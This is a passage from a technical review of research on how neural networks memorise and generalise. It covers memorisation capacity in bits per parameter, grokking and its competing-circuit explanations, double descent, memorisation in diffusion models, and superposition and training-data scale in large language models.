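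The models memorised the sequences roughly in order of rank, so the highest memorised rank shows roughly how many sequences a model has memorised. This number grew in proportion to the number of parameters, at about 0.005 sequences per parameter in the one-layer models and 0.01 in the 12-layer models. At 100 bits per sequence, these rates equal about 0.5 and 1 bit per parameter.

Rare sequences needed fewer presentations than common ones. The number of presentations before memorisation, nₖ, fell with rank as

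nₖ ∝ k^(−α)

with α of about 0.7 for 12 layers and 0.85 for one layer. A sequence ten times as rare therefore needed about five times fewer presentations in the deeper models and seven times fewer in the shallow ones. All the sequences are equally random, so the rare ones are no easier. They do come up later in training, though, which suggests that the models had become better at memorising by then. Nguyen and colleagues call this meta-memorisation.

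The exponent α also determines how fast memorisation speeds up. Suppose that a presentation at time t stores r(t) bits of a sequence, and let R(t) be the sum of r up to that time. A model memorises sequence k at the time τₖ when R(τₖ)/k reaches a fixed amount, so R(τₖ) is proportional to k. The number of presentations by then is proportional to τₖ/k, so τₖ is proportional to k^(1−α). Combining the two relations gives R(t) ∝ t^(1/(1−α)), and therefore

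r(t) ∝ t^β, with β = α/(1 − α)

This makes β about 2.3 for the 12-layer models and 5.7 for the one-layer models. While the law holds, doubling the training time makes each presentation about five times as effective in the 12-layer models and about fifty times as effective in the one-layer models. The fifty-fold figure is very uncertain, because β changes quickly when α is close to 1. Larger models followed the same law up to higher ranks, so they end up memorising faster.

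Nguyen and colleagues tested the effect directly by replacing all the sequences with new ones after 40,000 updates. Accuracy fell to chance and then recovered much faster than it had risen at the start of training. The largest one-layer model, with 57 million parameters, memorised some of the new sequences after a single presentation.

### Why the estimates differ

*Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2024) gives a third figure. Allen-Zhu and Li trained models with 1 million to 500 million parameters on biographies of up to 10 million invented people. Each person's birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and gender contain 47.6 bits, and the name adds a few more. They counted only the bits a model saved in predicting the words that carry these facts, because sentence patterns are not knowledge about anyone. After 1,000 presentations of each fact, the best models held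 at least 2 bits per parameter, and none held more than 2.3. At 2 bits per parameter, the facts about a million people, including their names, need about 27 million parameters.

Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, looked for the narrowest one-layer transformer that could learn a set of random facts perfectly. A fact had the form (Paris, capital of, France), and every entity and relation had its own token. The required width d grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts, N:

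d = 2.756 ln(N + 80.6) − 10.09

They conclude that capacity grows exponentially with width, whereas earlier studies reported linear growth. But this conclusion depends on which parameters are counted. With 49,920 facts about 16,640 entities, the answers contain about 700,000 bits, while the transformer had 4,617 parameters outside its table of token vectors. Those parameters would have to store about 150 bits each, several times what a 32-bit number can hold, so most of the information must be in the table. The table grows with the number of entities and made up 99% of all parameters at this size. Counting all parameters, Basareh and colleagues found 2.04 to 2.19 bits per parameter for their six largest datasets.

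In another experiment, the number of facts stayed at 9,216 while the number of entities fell from 9,216 to 96, which made the table much smaller. The required width rose from 6 to about 45. When all parameters are counted, this is about 2.2 bits per parameter with the large table and 1.8 with the small one, so the ratio changes little even when most parameters are outside the table.

| | Data | What counts as stored | Presentations per item | Bits per parameter |
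|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | Random sequences of 64 tokens | Every bit saved | Fewer for larger datasets | 3.5–3.8 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Invented biographies | Every bit saved on names and facts | 1,000 | 2 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Invented biographies | Every bit saved on names and facts | 100 | 1 |
| Basareh and colleagues | Random facts | Datasets learned without any error | Up to 40,000 | 2.0–2.2 |
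| Nguyen and colleagues | Random sequences of 100 bits | Sequences with 90% of bits correct | Very uneven | 0.5–1 |

Uneven sampling probably explains much of Nguyen and colleagues' low figure. Their 12-layer models processed about 51 million sequences. The most common sequence appeared about 4 million times, the one at rank 10,000 about 420 times, and the rarest about 40 times. By their estimate, a model with a million parameters holds about 10,000 sequences, so those at the edge of its capacity appeared only a few hundred times. With that few repetitions, Allen-Zhu and Li would expect between 1 and 2 bits per parameter. Nguyen and colleagues also used one fixed learning rate, at which their largest models failed to converge, and the loss was still falling slowly when training ended.

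The 90% threshold is stricter than it looks, because a model needs the first bits of a sequence to identify it and so can't recall those bits from memory. At rank 10,000 this takes about 17 bits, of which the model guesses half correctly, so even perfect memory gives an accuracy of only about 91.5%. The estimate leaves out sequences that fall just short, although the model may have memorised most of their bits. It also overcounts sequences that pass, counting 100 bits for each when the model can recall only about 83.

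Training methods can change both the measured capacity and the apparent scaling law. When Basareh and colleagues tuned only the learning rate and batch size, the required width grew roughly as N^0.75 instead of logarithmically. Random batches also caused sudden jumps in the loss that took many updates to reverse, so the researchers used every fact in every update. Morris and colleagues fixed the number of updates and the batch size, so models given larger datasets trained on each example fewer times, which can make their measured capacity too low.

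None of this explains why Morris and colleagues found more than 2 bits. Longer training doesn't explain it, since up to 40,000 presentations per fact gave about the same result as 1,000. Credit for partly stored examples doesn't either, because Allen-Zhu and Li also give it, and Song and Ye got 0.785 with the same accounting as Morris and colleagues. The type of data and the details of training could still explain the difference. A figure in bits per parameter therefore depends on the model, data and training method together, and seems uncertain by about a factor of two even for well-trained models.

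A network may also leave examples unlearned when it seems to have room for them. In *Capacity Matters*, Changalidis and Härmä (2025) trained one-layer transformers on facts from a medical database. The network learned 46,811 of 50,000 facts, but it learned 86,776 when trained on 100,000, so it should have had room for the 3,189 it missed in the smaller dataset. The researchers could not explain this. However, each medical concept had its own token, so the larger dataset probably came with a larger table of token vectors and therefore more parameters.

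### Where the stored sequences are

In most transformers, each layer consists of attention heads followed by an MLP, which processes each position separately. Nguyen and colleagues used their switch between datasets to find which part stores the sequences. After training on the new sequences, a one-layer model had forgotten the old ones. They then restored its MLP weights from just before the switch but kept its new attention weights. Without further training, the combined model predicted the old sequences better than chance.

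So the old MLP weights contained information about the old sequences that the new attention weights could still use. Recall was only partly restored. The opposite swap, with old attention weights and new MLP weights, would help show how much information the attention heads store.

Their other tests suggest that the attention heads provide a kind of address that works for any sequence, and that the MLP learns what to predict at each address. A linear classifier identified which of 1,000 new sequences the model was processing with more than 80% accuracy from the heads' output, but its accuracy stayed well below 50% from the MLP's output. Many heads also attended to the same fixed positions regardless of how much of the sequence had appeared. This would explain meta-memorisation, since a model that already produces good addresses only needs to learn what to predict at the addresses for new sequences.

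Attention layers can also store facts, though less easily than MLPs. When Allen-Zhu and Li removed all the MLPs, their models still stored about 2 bits per parameter after 1,000 presentations of each fact. After 100 presentations, the models without MLPs stored less than two-thirds as much as those with them.

### How the weights encode them

The exact solution for the toy network, W = λUXᵀ, is the same as the sum

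W = λ Σₖ uₖXₖᵀ

Each term links one example Xₖ to its own corner uₖ, and the sum is called an associative memory. Multiplying it by a stored example returns the corresponding corner, with little interference if the examples are almost perpendicular.

*Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2026) describes associative memory as the common picture of how transformers store facts, and contrasts it with "geometric memory". Suppose a model learns that A is linked to B and B to C. In an associative memory, the vectors for A, B and C can point anywhere, because a separate table of weights records the links. In a geometric memory, linked items have similar vectors, so A and C also end up fairly close, even if they never appeared together in training.

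The experiments used large graphs in which many paths branch out from one central point. The models memorised every link and learned to list the full path to some of the endpoints, and could then do the same for endpoints whose full paths they had never seen. With a pure lookup table, a model would have to discover how to chain many lookups, and the training gave it no guidance on the intermediate steps. The geometry also appeared when it was no more compact than a lookup table. This is further evidence that a network may connect the items it stores even when it has enough capacity to store them separately.

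Transformers do not seem to need the extreme precision that the toy network needs for its larger polygons. Allen-Zhu and Li rounded the weights of trained models to 8 bits without a noticeable loss of knowledge. Rounding to 4 bits reduced their capacity to about 0.7 bits per parameter.

In theory, parameters with higher precision could store far more. Basareh and colleagues cite a proof that a transformer needs only about √N parameters to memorise N facts, ignoring logarithmic factors. But N arbitrary yes-or-no facts contain N bits, so each parameter would have to hold about √N bits, or 1,000 bits for a million facts.

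### Writing the weights by hand

Someone who fully understood how a network encodes what it has memorised could write down the weights without training. *Progress report on a Toy Model Of Memorization* (2025) describes an attempt to do this for a simple network that learns a table of random bits. The trained network stored about 2 bits per parameter and spread the information across all its neurons. The best network constructed by hand stored 1.58 bits per parameter.

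A later experiment used random facts, each pairing two input tokens with a label. In one-layer transformers, adding an MLP let the network learn between 60% and 373% more facts, depending on its other components. Replacing attention with a plain sum of the two token vectors worked as well or better, probably because there were only two tokens to combine and learned attention was harder to train.

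The researchers then designed weights for an MLP with fewer neurons than labels. They assigned each label a set of neurons, with overlap between the sets. They chose the input weights so that, for every fact with a given label, all of that label's neurons receive zero or less and therefore output zero after the ReLU. Each active neuron lowers the score of every label whose set includes it. The correct label therefore scores exactly zero, and a wrong label scores below zero if any of its neurons is active. Like the toy network, this design relies on the ReLU to map a range of inputs to exactly zero.

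When 90% of the answers had to be correct, the handmade networks could hold about a tenth as many facts as trained networks, and this number grew almost as fast with size. Training the output weights while keeping the handmade input weights reduced the gap to a factor of 3.5. When every answer had to be correct, the fully handmade networks fell further behind the trained ones as size increased.

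## Which comes first in training, memorising or generalising

Capacity estimates describe a network at the end of training. During training, a small network can memorise examples and later replace them with a general rule, or it can learn a general pattern first and memorise its training data later. The toy network sometimes does one or the other for a short time.

### Short-lived solutions in the toy model

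In Jermyn's experiments with the toy network of Henighan and colleagues, some networks stored an example and later dropped it. This happened in runs that Jermyn called near misses, where the training set held barely enough copies of the example. At T = 10,000 without copies, some networks instead learned features and then lost them. Those runs fall in Jermyn's disordered middle regime.

By the rough estimates given earlier, the competing options lower the training loss by similar amounts in both episodes. The first episode occurred near T/n copies and the second at T = n. A small change elsewhere in the network could then decide which option survives.

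Features may have come first at T = 10,000 because a pentagon of features needs only small weights, whereas storing many examples needs large ones, which take thousands of updates to grow. A network could therefore learn features early and lose them once larger weights allowed a lower training loss. This is a guess, since Jermyn reported the episodes without explaining them, but it fits the finding that longer training enlarges the bump in test loss.

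### Grokking

Other small networks change from memorising to generalising very late in training, and the change lasts. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer with about 400,000 parameters on division modulo 97, where 1/2 is 49 because 2 × 49 = 98 wraps around to 1. The network trained on a random half of the 9,312 possible divisions. Each number was a separate symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 5 comes after 4.

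The network answered nearly all the training divisions correctly within 1,000 updates. It showed very little sign of generalising to the other half until about 100,000 updates, and it needed close to a million to get nearly all of those right. Power and colleagues named this delayed jump grokking. The training answers contain only about 31,000 bits, far less than a transformer of this size can store, so a lack of storage capacity did not force the network to generalise.

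Grokking was typical when the training set was barely large enough for the network to generalise. With more data, training and test accuracy rose at closer to the same time. As the training set shrank, the delay between memorising and generalising grew steeply. When the network trained on 25–30% of a table of permutations of five objects, removing another 1% of the data lengthened the median time to generalise by 40–50%. Weight decay more than halved the amount of data the network needed to generalise. For the most complicated formulas, the network only memorised, even when it trained on 95% of the table.

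### Two competing solutions

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, attribute the delay in generalising to competition between two internal mechanisms, or circuits, one that stores the training answers and one that computes the rule. Grokking occurs if the memorising circuit forms faster but the rule circuit is more efficient, meaning it produces equally confident answers with smaller weights.

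The network keeps changing after it has fitted the training set because its loss is not yet at a minimum. Under cross-entropy, more confident correct answers always lower the loss. Larger weights give more confidence, but weight decay penalises them. The circuit that computes the rule gives the same confidence at a lower penalty than the circuit that stores the answers, so training strengthens the rule circuit and weakens the other. Test accuracy rises once the rule circuit has more influence on the output than the stored answers.

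Varma and colleagues tested this reasoning in a simulation with two fixed lookup tables, where training adjusted only the strength of each. The simulation reproduced grokking. When they made the generalising table less efficient, test loss stayed high, and when training strengthened both tables at the same speed, the delay in generalising disappeared.

The account also predicts a critical dataset size at which the rule becomes more efficient than memorising. Every additional example gives the memorising circuit more to store, so it needs larger weights for the same confidence, while the rule circuit handles new examples without changing. Measurements on addition modulo 113 matched this. Networks trained on random answers, which they could only memorise, needed larger weights as the training set grew, and networks that had learned the rule did not.

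Two further predictions were more surprising. Varma and colleagues took networks that had learned addition from the full table and continued training them on a small part of it. When that part was below a certain size, test accuracy collapsed almost to zero, although the networks already knew the rule and saw no new examples, an effect they called ungrokking. This critical size was the same for every weight decay, as predicted, because the strength of the penalty does not change which circuit is more efficient. They also expected that networks trained near the critical size might generalise only partly. At least 6 of 200 runs did, including one that ended with a test accuracy of 83%.

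Jermyn likewise found that weight decay did not move the toy network's switch to features, but efficiency cannot explain that switch. A pentagon of features needs weights no larger than five stored examples do, so if weight size determined when the network switched, it would switch at about five examples instead of several thousand. It switches later because the pentagon hardly lowers the training loss, whereas stored examples can bring it to zero. The efficiency argument applies only when both solutions fit the training data, as they do in modular arithmetic.

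### How the size of the weights affects the delay

In *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026) tested the role of the weights by controlling them directly. They measured the norm, or overall size, of the weights in a two-layer network that learned addition modulo 59. In ordinary training, the norm rose while the network memorised, then fell under weight decay. Test accuracy passed 90% when the norm reached about 55, and this value varied by only 1–2% when they changed the size of the training set.

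That looks like a threshold, so they next held the norm at a fixed value after the network had memorised the training set:

| Norm, relative to its usual value at grokking | Median updates until the network generalised |
|---|---|
| 0.85 | 1,492 |
| 1.00 | 4,077 |
| 1.15 | 13,426 |
| 1.30 | 27,925 |

The networks generalised at every setting, so they do not have to reach a particular norm to generalise. Over most of the range, the time to generalise grew in proportion to e^(7.5ρ), where ρ is the relative norm in the left column, so a norm 10% higher roughly doubled the delay. This is compatible with the efficiency account, because a network with a fixed norm can still gain confidence by moving weight from the memorising circuit to the rule circuit. The result does not carry over to every architecture, because the norm's effect on the delay mostly disappeared with LayerNorm, which many transformers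 use to rescale the activity inside the network.

Weight decay cannot be the whole explanation. Power and colleagues switched it off in their main run to show how late generalisation can begin. *To Grok Grokking* (2026) also cites work by Gromov in which two-layer networks grokked modular arithmetic without any regularisation. Varma and colleagues call grokking without weight decay the biggest limitation of their account. They suspect that gradient descent is itself somewhat biased towards efficient circuits, which adds to the effect of weight decay.

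Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found delayed generalisation in methods other than neural networks, including linear regression. A regression with two coefficients shows one way it can arise. Suppose the true coefficients are (1, 0), training starts from (0, 5), and the only training example has input (1, 0) and target 1. With a small step size, the first coefficient approaches 1 roughly as 1 − e^(−t), where t is the training time, so the training error is tiny by t = 5. The example contains no information about the second coefficient, which shrinks only through weight decay. With a weight decay strength of 0.001, this coefficient is 5e^(−0.001t), which falls below 0.1 at about t = 3,900. If predictions count as correct only when they are within 0.1 of the truth, accuracy on the test input (0, 1) jumps from 0 to 1 at that point, although the coefficient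 shrinks smoothly throughout training.

### Is grokking a form of double descent?

In the main run of Power and colleagues, validation loss rose from about update 100 to update 100,000 and then began a second descent. This counts as double descent if the term refers only to the shape of the curve. Researchers disagree about whether grokking and double descent have a common cause.

Davies, Langosco and Krueger (2023), in *Unifying Grokking and Double Descent*, argue that they do. In their account, a network first learns simple heuristics that also work on new data, then patterns that fit only the training examples, and finally slower patterns that generalise well and win in the end. Good heuristics produce a test accuracy that rises, dips and recovers, as in double descent. With poor heuristics, test accuracy stays near chance until the slow patterns take over, as in grokking. They model the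 share of training examples that pattern i gets right at time t as

pᵢ(t) = γᵢ / (1 + e^(−αᵢ(t − bᵢ)))

where γᵢ is the highest share it can reach, αᵢ is its learning speed and bᵢ is the time at which it reaches half of γᵢ. Changing γ for the heuristics and the slow patterns turns one kind of curve into the other. This is weak support, because a model with so many adjustable constants can produce many shapes.

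Davies and colleagues' experiments on division modulo 97 are better evidence. The network soon learned that zero divided by anything is zero, which covers about 1% of the table. It then did worse than chance on the rest of the test set while it memorised, so accuracy rose and dipped slightly early in the grokking run. They also predicted that increasing model size could have the same effect as training for longer. They trained transformers of increasing width for 400,000 updates, and the final test loss rose around the width at which the network could fit the training set, then fell steeply at larger widths.

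Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities*, explain the effect of width with the critical dataset size. On addition modulo 113, a one-layer transformer of width 64 needed about 3,000 examples for near-perfect test accuracy, and one of width 32 needed about 4,000. Wider networks could also memorise more random answers. With a small training set, three things can therefore happen as the width increases:

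- A very narrow network cannot memorise every example, and learning part of the rule is the only way to lower its training loss further.
- A somewhat wider network can memorise everything, and at that width memorising is still more efficient than the rule.
- For a very wide network the rule is more efficient, so it memorises first and generalises later.

Test accuracy then rises, falls and rises again as the network gets wider. Huang and colleagues predicted that a harder rule would deepen the dip, and it did when they replaced a + b with (a + b)² and kept 3,000 training examples. This result supports their account of modular arithmetic, but the dip has a different cause from the peak in test error in linear regression. Linear regression has no second circuit, and its error grows because the fit divides by small singular values.

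*Two Speeds of Learning* (Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues, 2026) applied the same measurements to both phenomena and found different patterns inside the networks. The study examined a network's final layer separately from the representation, the activity that enters that layer, and measured how easily a straight cut can separate the classes in the representation. In grokking, the representation improved gradually from early in training. On test data, between 5% and 50% of the total improvement came before test accuracy began to rise, depending on the task and architecture. Accuracy jumped late because the final layer had adapted mainly to the training examples.

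In their example of double descent over training time with wrong labels, the representation got worse while test accuracy fell. During the recovery, the wrong labels increasingly dominated the updates to the final layer. There was no double descent without label noise. This counts against a common cause, but only for the kind of double descent that needs label noise. The toy network's loss and the validation loss of Power and colleagues both peaked without wrong labels.

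Truong and colleagues also treat the two phenomena as distinct, because double descent in a linear model follows different mathematical laws near its transition. *Deep Exploration of Epoch-wise Double Descent in Noisy Data* (2026) reviews several attempts to unify them and concludes that the mechanism of double descent in deep networks is still not fully understood. In both phenomena, a solution that generalises badly is replaced by one that generalises better, but the reason seems to differ between linear regression, modular arithmetic and networks with noisy labels.

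### A general rule underneath memorised labels

Both the memorising circuit and the rule circuit can remain after they compete. *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024) summarises earlier work by Nanda and colleagues that divides grokking into memorisation, formation of the rule circuit and a final clean-up that removes the stored answers. If some training answers are wrong, the network can complete the clean-up only by once again giving answers that don't match them.

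Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, trained two-layer networks on half the table for addition modulo 113, after replacing up to 80% of the training answers with random wrong ones. Even at 80%, the correct answer to a sum is about 28 times as likely to appear as any particular wrong answer, because the errors are spread over 112 alternatives.

To look for the rule, Liu and Lu used a known solution for networks that square their hidden values instead of applying a ReLU. Each hidden neuron has a frequency ω, a whole number, and three phases. With θ = 2πω/113, it computes

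(cos(θa + φ₁) + cos(θb + φ₂))²

for the inputs a and b. Multiplying out the square gives, among other terms, cos(θ(a + b) + φ₁ + φ₂), which depends on the sum. The neuron adds its value to the score of each possible answer k in proportion to cos(θk + φ₃). If φ₃ = φ₁ + φ₂, the result contains the term ½cos(θ(a + b − k)), which is largest when k is the correct answer. The remaining terms depend on the phases or on a − b, and largely cancel when many neurons with different phases are added together.

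The trained ReLU networks contained nearly the same structure. Liu and Lu kept only the strongest frequency in each neuron's weights. When 80% of the answers in the training set were wrong, the filtered network still reached almost perfect test accuracy, although the unfiltered one did badly. The removed part, run as a separate network, reproduced the wrong answers and did poorly on new sums. The original network had therefore learned the rule, but the wrong answers it had memorised masked it. Merullo and colleagues found something similar in their image classifier, which predicted the true labels of many mislabelled photographs after they removed flat directions.

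At the very start of training, accuracy also rose earlier on the wrong answers than on the correct ones, contrary to the common view that networks fit typical examples before exceptions. Liu and Lu think this happened because each wrong answer affects the weights more when every update uses the whole training set. They saw the same order with mislabelled handwritten digits.

Low test accuracy is poor evidence that a network has failed to learn a rule. Huang and colleagues, for example, trained transformers on modular addition alongside a pure memorisation task. Test accuracy on addition stayed near zero until the models were about 1,570 times as large as addition alone required. Some of the smaller models may still have learned the rule, which researchers could check with a frequency filter.

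The filter works only because researchers know what the rule for modular addition looks like. Liu and Lu also tried a method that does not require this knowledge, which sorts whole neurons into a generalising group and a memorising group. It raised test accuracy less than the filter did, which suggests that many neurons contribute to both generalising and memorising.

### Image generators that copy later

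Small image generators, by contrast, usually generalise before they memorise. A diffusion model learns to remove random noise from training images, and it generates a picture by starting from pure noise and removing a little at a time. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (Favero, 2025) describes the training of diffusion models as a race between memorisation and generalisation, in which generalisation normally leads at first.

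Copying is nevertheless what the training loss rewards in the end. Suppose the training images are x₁, …, x_T, and y is one of them plus random noise of standard deviation s. The guess with the lowest average squared error is a weighted average of all the training images, in which image i has a weight proportional to

exp(−‖y − xᵢ‖² / 2s²)

Suppose the training set has two "images", the numbers 0 and 1, and the noisy input y is 0.4. When the noise level s is 1, the best guess at the original image is 0.475, a blend of the two. When s is 0.1, the best guess is 0.00005, which is almost a copy of the nearer image. Generation ends with very little noise, so a model that had fully minimised its training loss would produce only its training images.

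This is why the order differs from that in grokking. In modular arithmetic, the rule gives the right answer for every training example, so memorising achieves no lower training loss than the rule, and weight decay can favour the rule. An image generator that has learned the true distribution has a higher training loss than one that copies, so it generalises only until training reaches the copying solution.

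*Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization* (Marion and Wu, 2026) cites two independent 2025 studies, by Bonnaire and colleagues and by Favero and colleagues, which found that the number of updates before memorisation begins grows in proportion to training set size. Marion and Wu tested this on 2,048 to 16,384 photographs from CIFAR-10, with models of 3 million to 201 million parameters. They took memorisation to begin when test loss started to separate from training loss.

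The number of training steps before memorisation began was proportional to the number of images and inversely proportional to the batch size, so memorisation began after roughly the same number of passes through the training set, whatever its size. Marion and Wu conclude that large generators seldom copy because training stops long before they reach that point. The delay probably gives less protection to images that occur many times in the training set, because the model sees them more often in each pass.

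Larger models started to memorise sooner, but they produced better images before memorisation began. More capacity therefore didn't simply mean worse generalisation.

Marion and Wu also found an unexpected double descent. The distance between the generated images as a group and real ones fell, rose and fell again during training, whether the real images were training or test photographs. Ordinary overfitting would have affected the two comparisons differently. They suspected that the model learns to remove strong and weak noise at different speeds, but the losses at separate noise levels showed no such pattern. The effect did not appear in similar experiments on ImageNet, a larger collection of photographs, and remains unexplained.

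A generator can avoid copying its training data without learning the whole distribution. In an earlier experiment, Kadkhodaie and colleagues trained two diffusion models on separate sets of faces. With enough training images, both models turned the same starting noise into almost the same new face. In *Memorisation, convergence and generalisation in generative models*, Maillard and Goldt (2026) worked out what this agreement means for linear generators. Their data have n dimensions, with variance 1 + β in one direction and 1 in all the others.

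In this model, copying declines quickly as the number of training examples, T, grows. With light regularisation, the similarity between a generated sample and the closest training example falls roughly as √(2 log T / T), from 0.30 at a hundred examples to 0.04 at ten thousand. Two separately trained generators start to agree when T is comparable to n, but they learn the special direction, the most important one in the data, only once T exceeds n/β². For n = 1,000 and β = 0.5, that threshold is 4,000 examples, by which point the theory already predicts agreement above 0.9, where 1 is perfect.

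### Spurious attractors

In *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models*, Pham (2026) describes the move away from copying by treating a diffusion model as an associative memory, which recovers a stored pattern from a damaged version of it. Such a memory assigns an energy to every possible pattern, and recall lowers the energy until it reaches the nearest minimum. A minimum that nearby patterns move towards is called an attractor. A diffusion model removes noise from an image step by step in a similar way, with low energy corresponding to images to which the model assigns high probability.

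With few training images, each one is an attractor, and the model copies them. When there are more images than the model can store, some attractors match no training image. Physicists have long known of such spurious attractors in older memory networks, where they can be mixtures of stored patterns. With still more data, the separate energy minima merge into a continuous low-energy region, and the model generates new images from anywhere in it.

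Pham illustrates this with points drawn from a circle in the plane. A model trained on two points has two separate attractors. With nine points, attractors appear where there are no training points, and with 1,000, the low-energy region follows the whole circle.

A simple calculation suggests how an attractor can form between training points. If a model blurs each point on a line into a bell curve of width s, two points more than 2s apart produce two peaks in the combined probability, but closer points produce only one, halfway between them. A network that is too smooth to tell neighbouring examples apart could therefore be drawn towards a point between them.

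To find spurious attractors in image generators, Pham generated four times as many images as there were training images and sorted them by their nearest neighbours. An image close to a training image counts as memorised. An image far from every training image but close to another generated one counts as spurious, since the model has produced nearly the same new image more than once. The rest count as generalised. On four image collections, the share of spurious images rose and fell around the change from memorising to generalising. In larger models, this change occurred at larger training set sizes, as one would expect if they can store more. Generating eight times as many images as the training set revealed more spurious ones near the peak, so the measured share depends partly on the method.

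The toy network's disordered middle regime also lies between storing examples and learning features, so the disorder may consist of spurious attractors.

The comparison is unproven, because the toy network rebuilds its input in a single step and has no attractors unless someone feeds its output back in. Even then, its stored examples would not attract nearby inputs as Pham's do. The exact solution for perpendicular examples greatly magnifies small differences in length from a stored example, so repeated steps would move away from it. The errors also differ, since outputs in Jermyn's middle regime could be far too long, whereas Pham's spurious images differ from their nearest training images in particular details. Trained networks may behave differently from the exact solution. One could test this by repeatedly feeding their outputs back in, rescaled to length 1 each time, and checking whether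 they settle on patterns that match no training example.

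## What the small models say about large language models

Henighan and colleagues left open whether their account of memorisation applies to real networks. Their toy network has two hidden dimensions and 30,000 parameters, whereas a large language model has thousands of dimensions and billions of parameters. The account can apply to large models only if they also use superposition. If they do, how much it explains depends on how much training text a model has compared with how much it can store.

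### Superposition in language models

*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) tested for superposition through its effect on the loss. They trained ReLU output models of different widths m on unlimited data with up to 10,240 features, some much more common than others. They used weight decay to control how many features a network represented. Networks trained with strong weight decay kept only the most common features. Negative weight decay, which pushes every feature's arrow towards length 1, led networks to represent all the features in overlapping directions.

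The loss fell with width in both cases, but for different reasons. When a network drops features, its loss is proportional to how often those features occur. If the frequency of the feature of rank i is proportional to 1/i^α, with α above 1, the loss falls with width m as 1/m^(α−1), so the rate depends on the data.

A network that represents every feature makes errors because the features' directions overlap. The squared cosines between any direction and m perpendicular axes add up to 1, so the squared cosine between two random directions averages 1/m. The loss then falls as 1/m for a wide range of feature frequencies. It fell faster only when the frequencies were very uneven, with α above about 1.5.

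Liu and colleagues then examined four families of language models, OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token as a feature and took its direction from the last table of weights, which has one row per token. The mean squared overlap between rows fell roughly as 1/m. They fitted the loss with

L = C/m^a + L₀

where L₀ is the part that does not depend on width, and found a = 0.91 ± 0.04. Doubling the width therefore removes about 47% of the first term. Published results for another family, Chinchilla, imply an exponent of 0.88 ± 0.06.

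The overlaps alone are weak evidence. More than 50,000 tokens have to share at most a few thousand dimensions, and random directions would also overlap by 1/m. The exponent is a better test, but superposition is not its only possible cause. Liu and colleagues cite an earlier toy model in which the loss falls as 1/m because many parameters perform the same function and their independent errors average out. The larger models are also deeper, so the fit cannot separate the effect of width from that of depth. Liu and colleagues argue that both parts of the loss probably shrink at similar rates, because designers roughly balance width and depth.

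Tokens are also the simplest kind of feature. For more abstract ones, *Representational Capacity* (2026) points to sparse autoencoders, which have recovered directions for surnames and legal terms from a model's internal activity. But *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) cautions that superposition is an early theory that "may yet be disproven". Large models probably hold generalising features in superposition. The work of Liu and colleagues does not show whether large models hold individual examples in the same way, because the networks it studied received new data at every step and so had no examples to store.

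### Capacity compared with training text

Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, or about 7 terabytes by their estimate. At the 3.6 bits per parameter they measured in small transformers, this model can hold 28.8 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes, and its training data are about 2,000 times as large.

For 15 trillion tokens, 7 terabytes works out to 3.7 bits per token, which is a reasonable size for text compressed by a good language model. Raw English text takes about four characters, or 32 bits, per token, so the same tokens would fill around 60 terabytes uncompressed. The compressed size is the right one to compare with the capacity of 3.6 gigabytes, because that capacity is also measured in compressed bits.

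If the model spread its capacity evenly over the training text, it would hold about one bit for every 520 tokens. The toy network's polygons broke down when its training set contained between 0.4 and 2.6 bits per parameter, and the network switched to features at about 37 bits per parameter. The 8-billion-parameter model's training set contains about 7,000 bits per parameter.

The estimate extrapolates from models with at most 20 million parameters, but even an error by a factor of ten would leave the text 200 times too large to store. Morris and colleagues also checked a related prediction at a larger scale. In membership inference, someone tries to tell from a model's loss whether a given text was in its training set. From small models they derived a formula for how well this works, based on the ratio of capacity to dataset size. They then tested it on GPT-2 XL, which has 1.56 billion parameters:

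| Training sequences (64 tokens each) | Predicted score | Measured score |
|---|---|---|
| 19 million | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| 77 million | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| 171 million | 0.55 | 0.55 |

A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The largest dataset has only about 7 tokens per parameter, while the 8-billion-parameter model has almost 1,900. Such a model should therefore show no detectable sign of having been trained on an average passage.

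Features in such a corpus also recur far more than ten times, the point at which the toy network began to learn them. Chris Olah guessed that many features of language occur in fewer than one in ten million tokens. A feature that occurs in one in ten million tokens would still appear 1.5 million times in 15 trillion tokens.

### Does double descent matter in practice?

If large models are this far past the point where they could store their data, the peak in test loss should be hard to find. Jeffares and van der Schaar note that the peak generally does not appear when researchers plot the loss of language models against their size. They class double descent and grokking as edge cases that are surprising in the laboratory but seldom cause problems for people who build real systems. They think explaining each edge case separately may be no more useful than solving a puzzle.

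They still see a use for research on double descent, which can serve as a stress test for general theories of learning. This work has already produced better measures of model complexity and led researchers to rethink the bias–variance trade-off and the role of memorisation. They argue that an explanation is valuable if it also applies outside the setting that prompted it.

The argument from practice depends on new text being plentiful. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (*Pre-training under infinite compute*, 2025) cite estimates that web text grows by about 3% a year, while the computing power used for training grows fourfold. To imitate a future shortage, they trained models on only 200 million tokens. By the estimate above, a model with about 200 million parameters could store all of that text.

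With the usual weight decay of 0.1, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million, even though Kim and colleagues had chosen the best number of passes and the best learning rate for each size. They then tuned weight decay as well. The best value rose from 0.8 for 150 million parameters to 3.2 for the two largest models, and the loss now fell steadily with size:

L = 3.43 + 0.05 / N^1.02

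where N is the number of parameters in billions. The formula gives a loss of 3.78 for the smallest model and 3.47 for the largest.

These results support the idea that Jha and colleagues used too little weight decay to see a benefit. Kim and colleagues point out that work on double descent in regression, including work by Nakkiran and colleagues, had predicted the steady improvement. That prediction supports Jeffares and van der Schaar's claim that double descent has explanatory value, but it also makes double descent more relevant in practice than they suggest.

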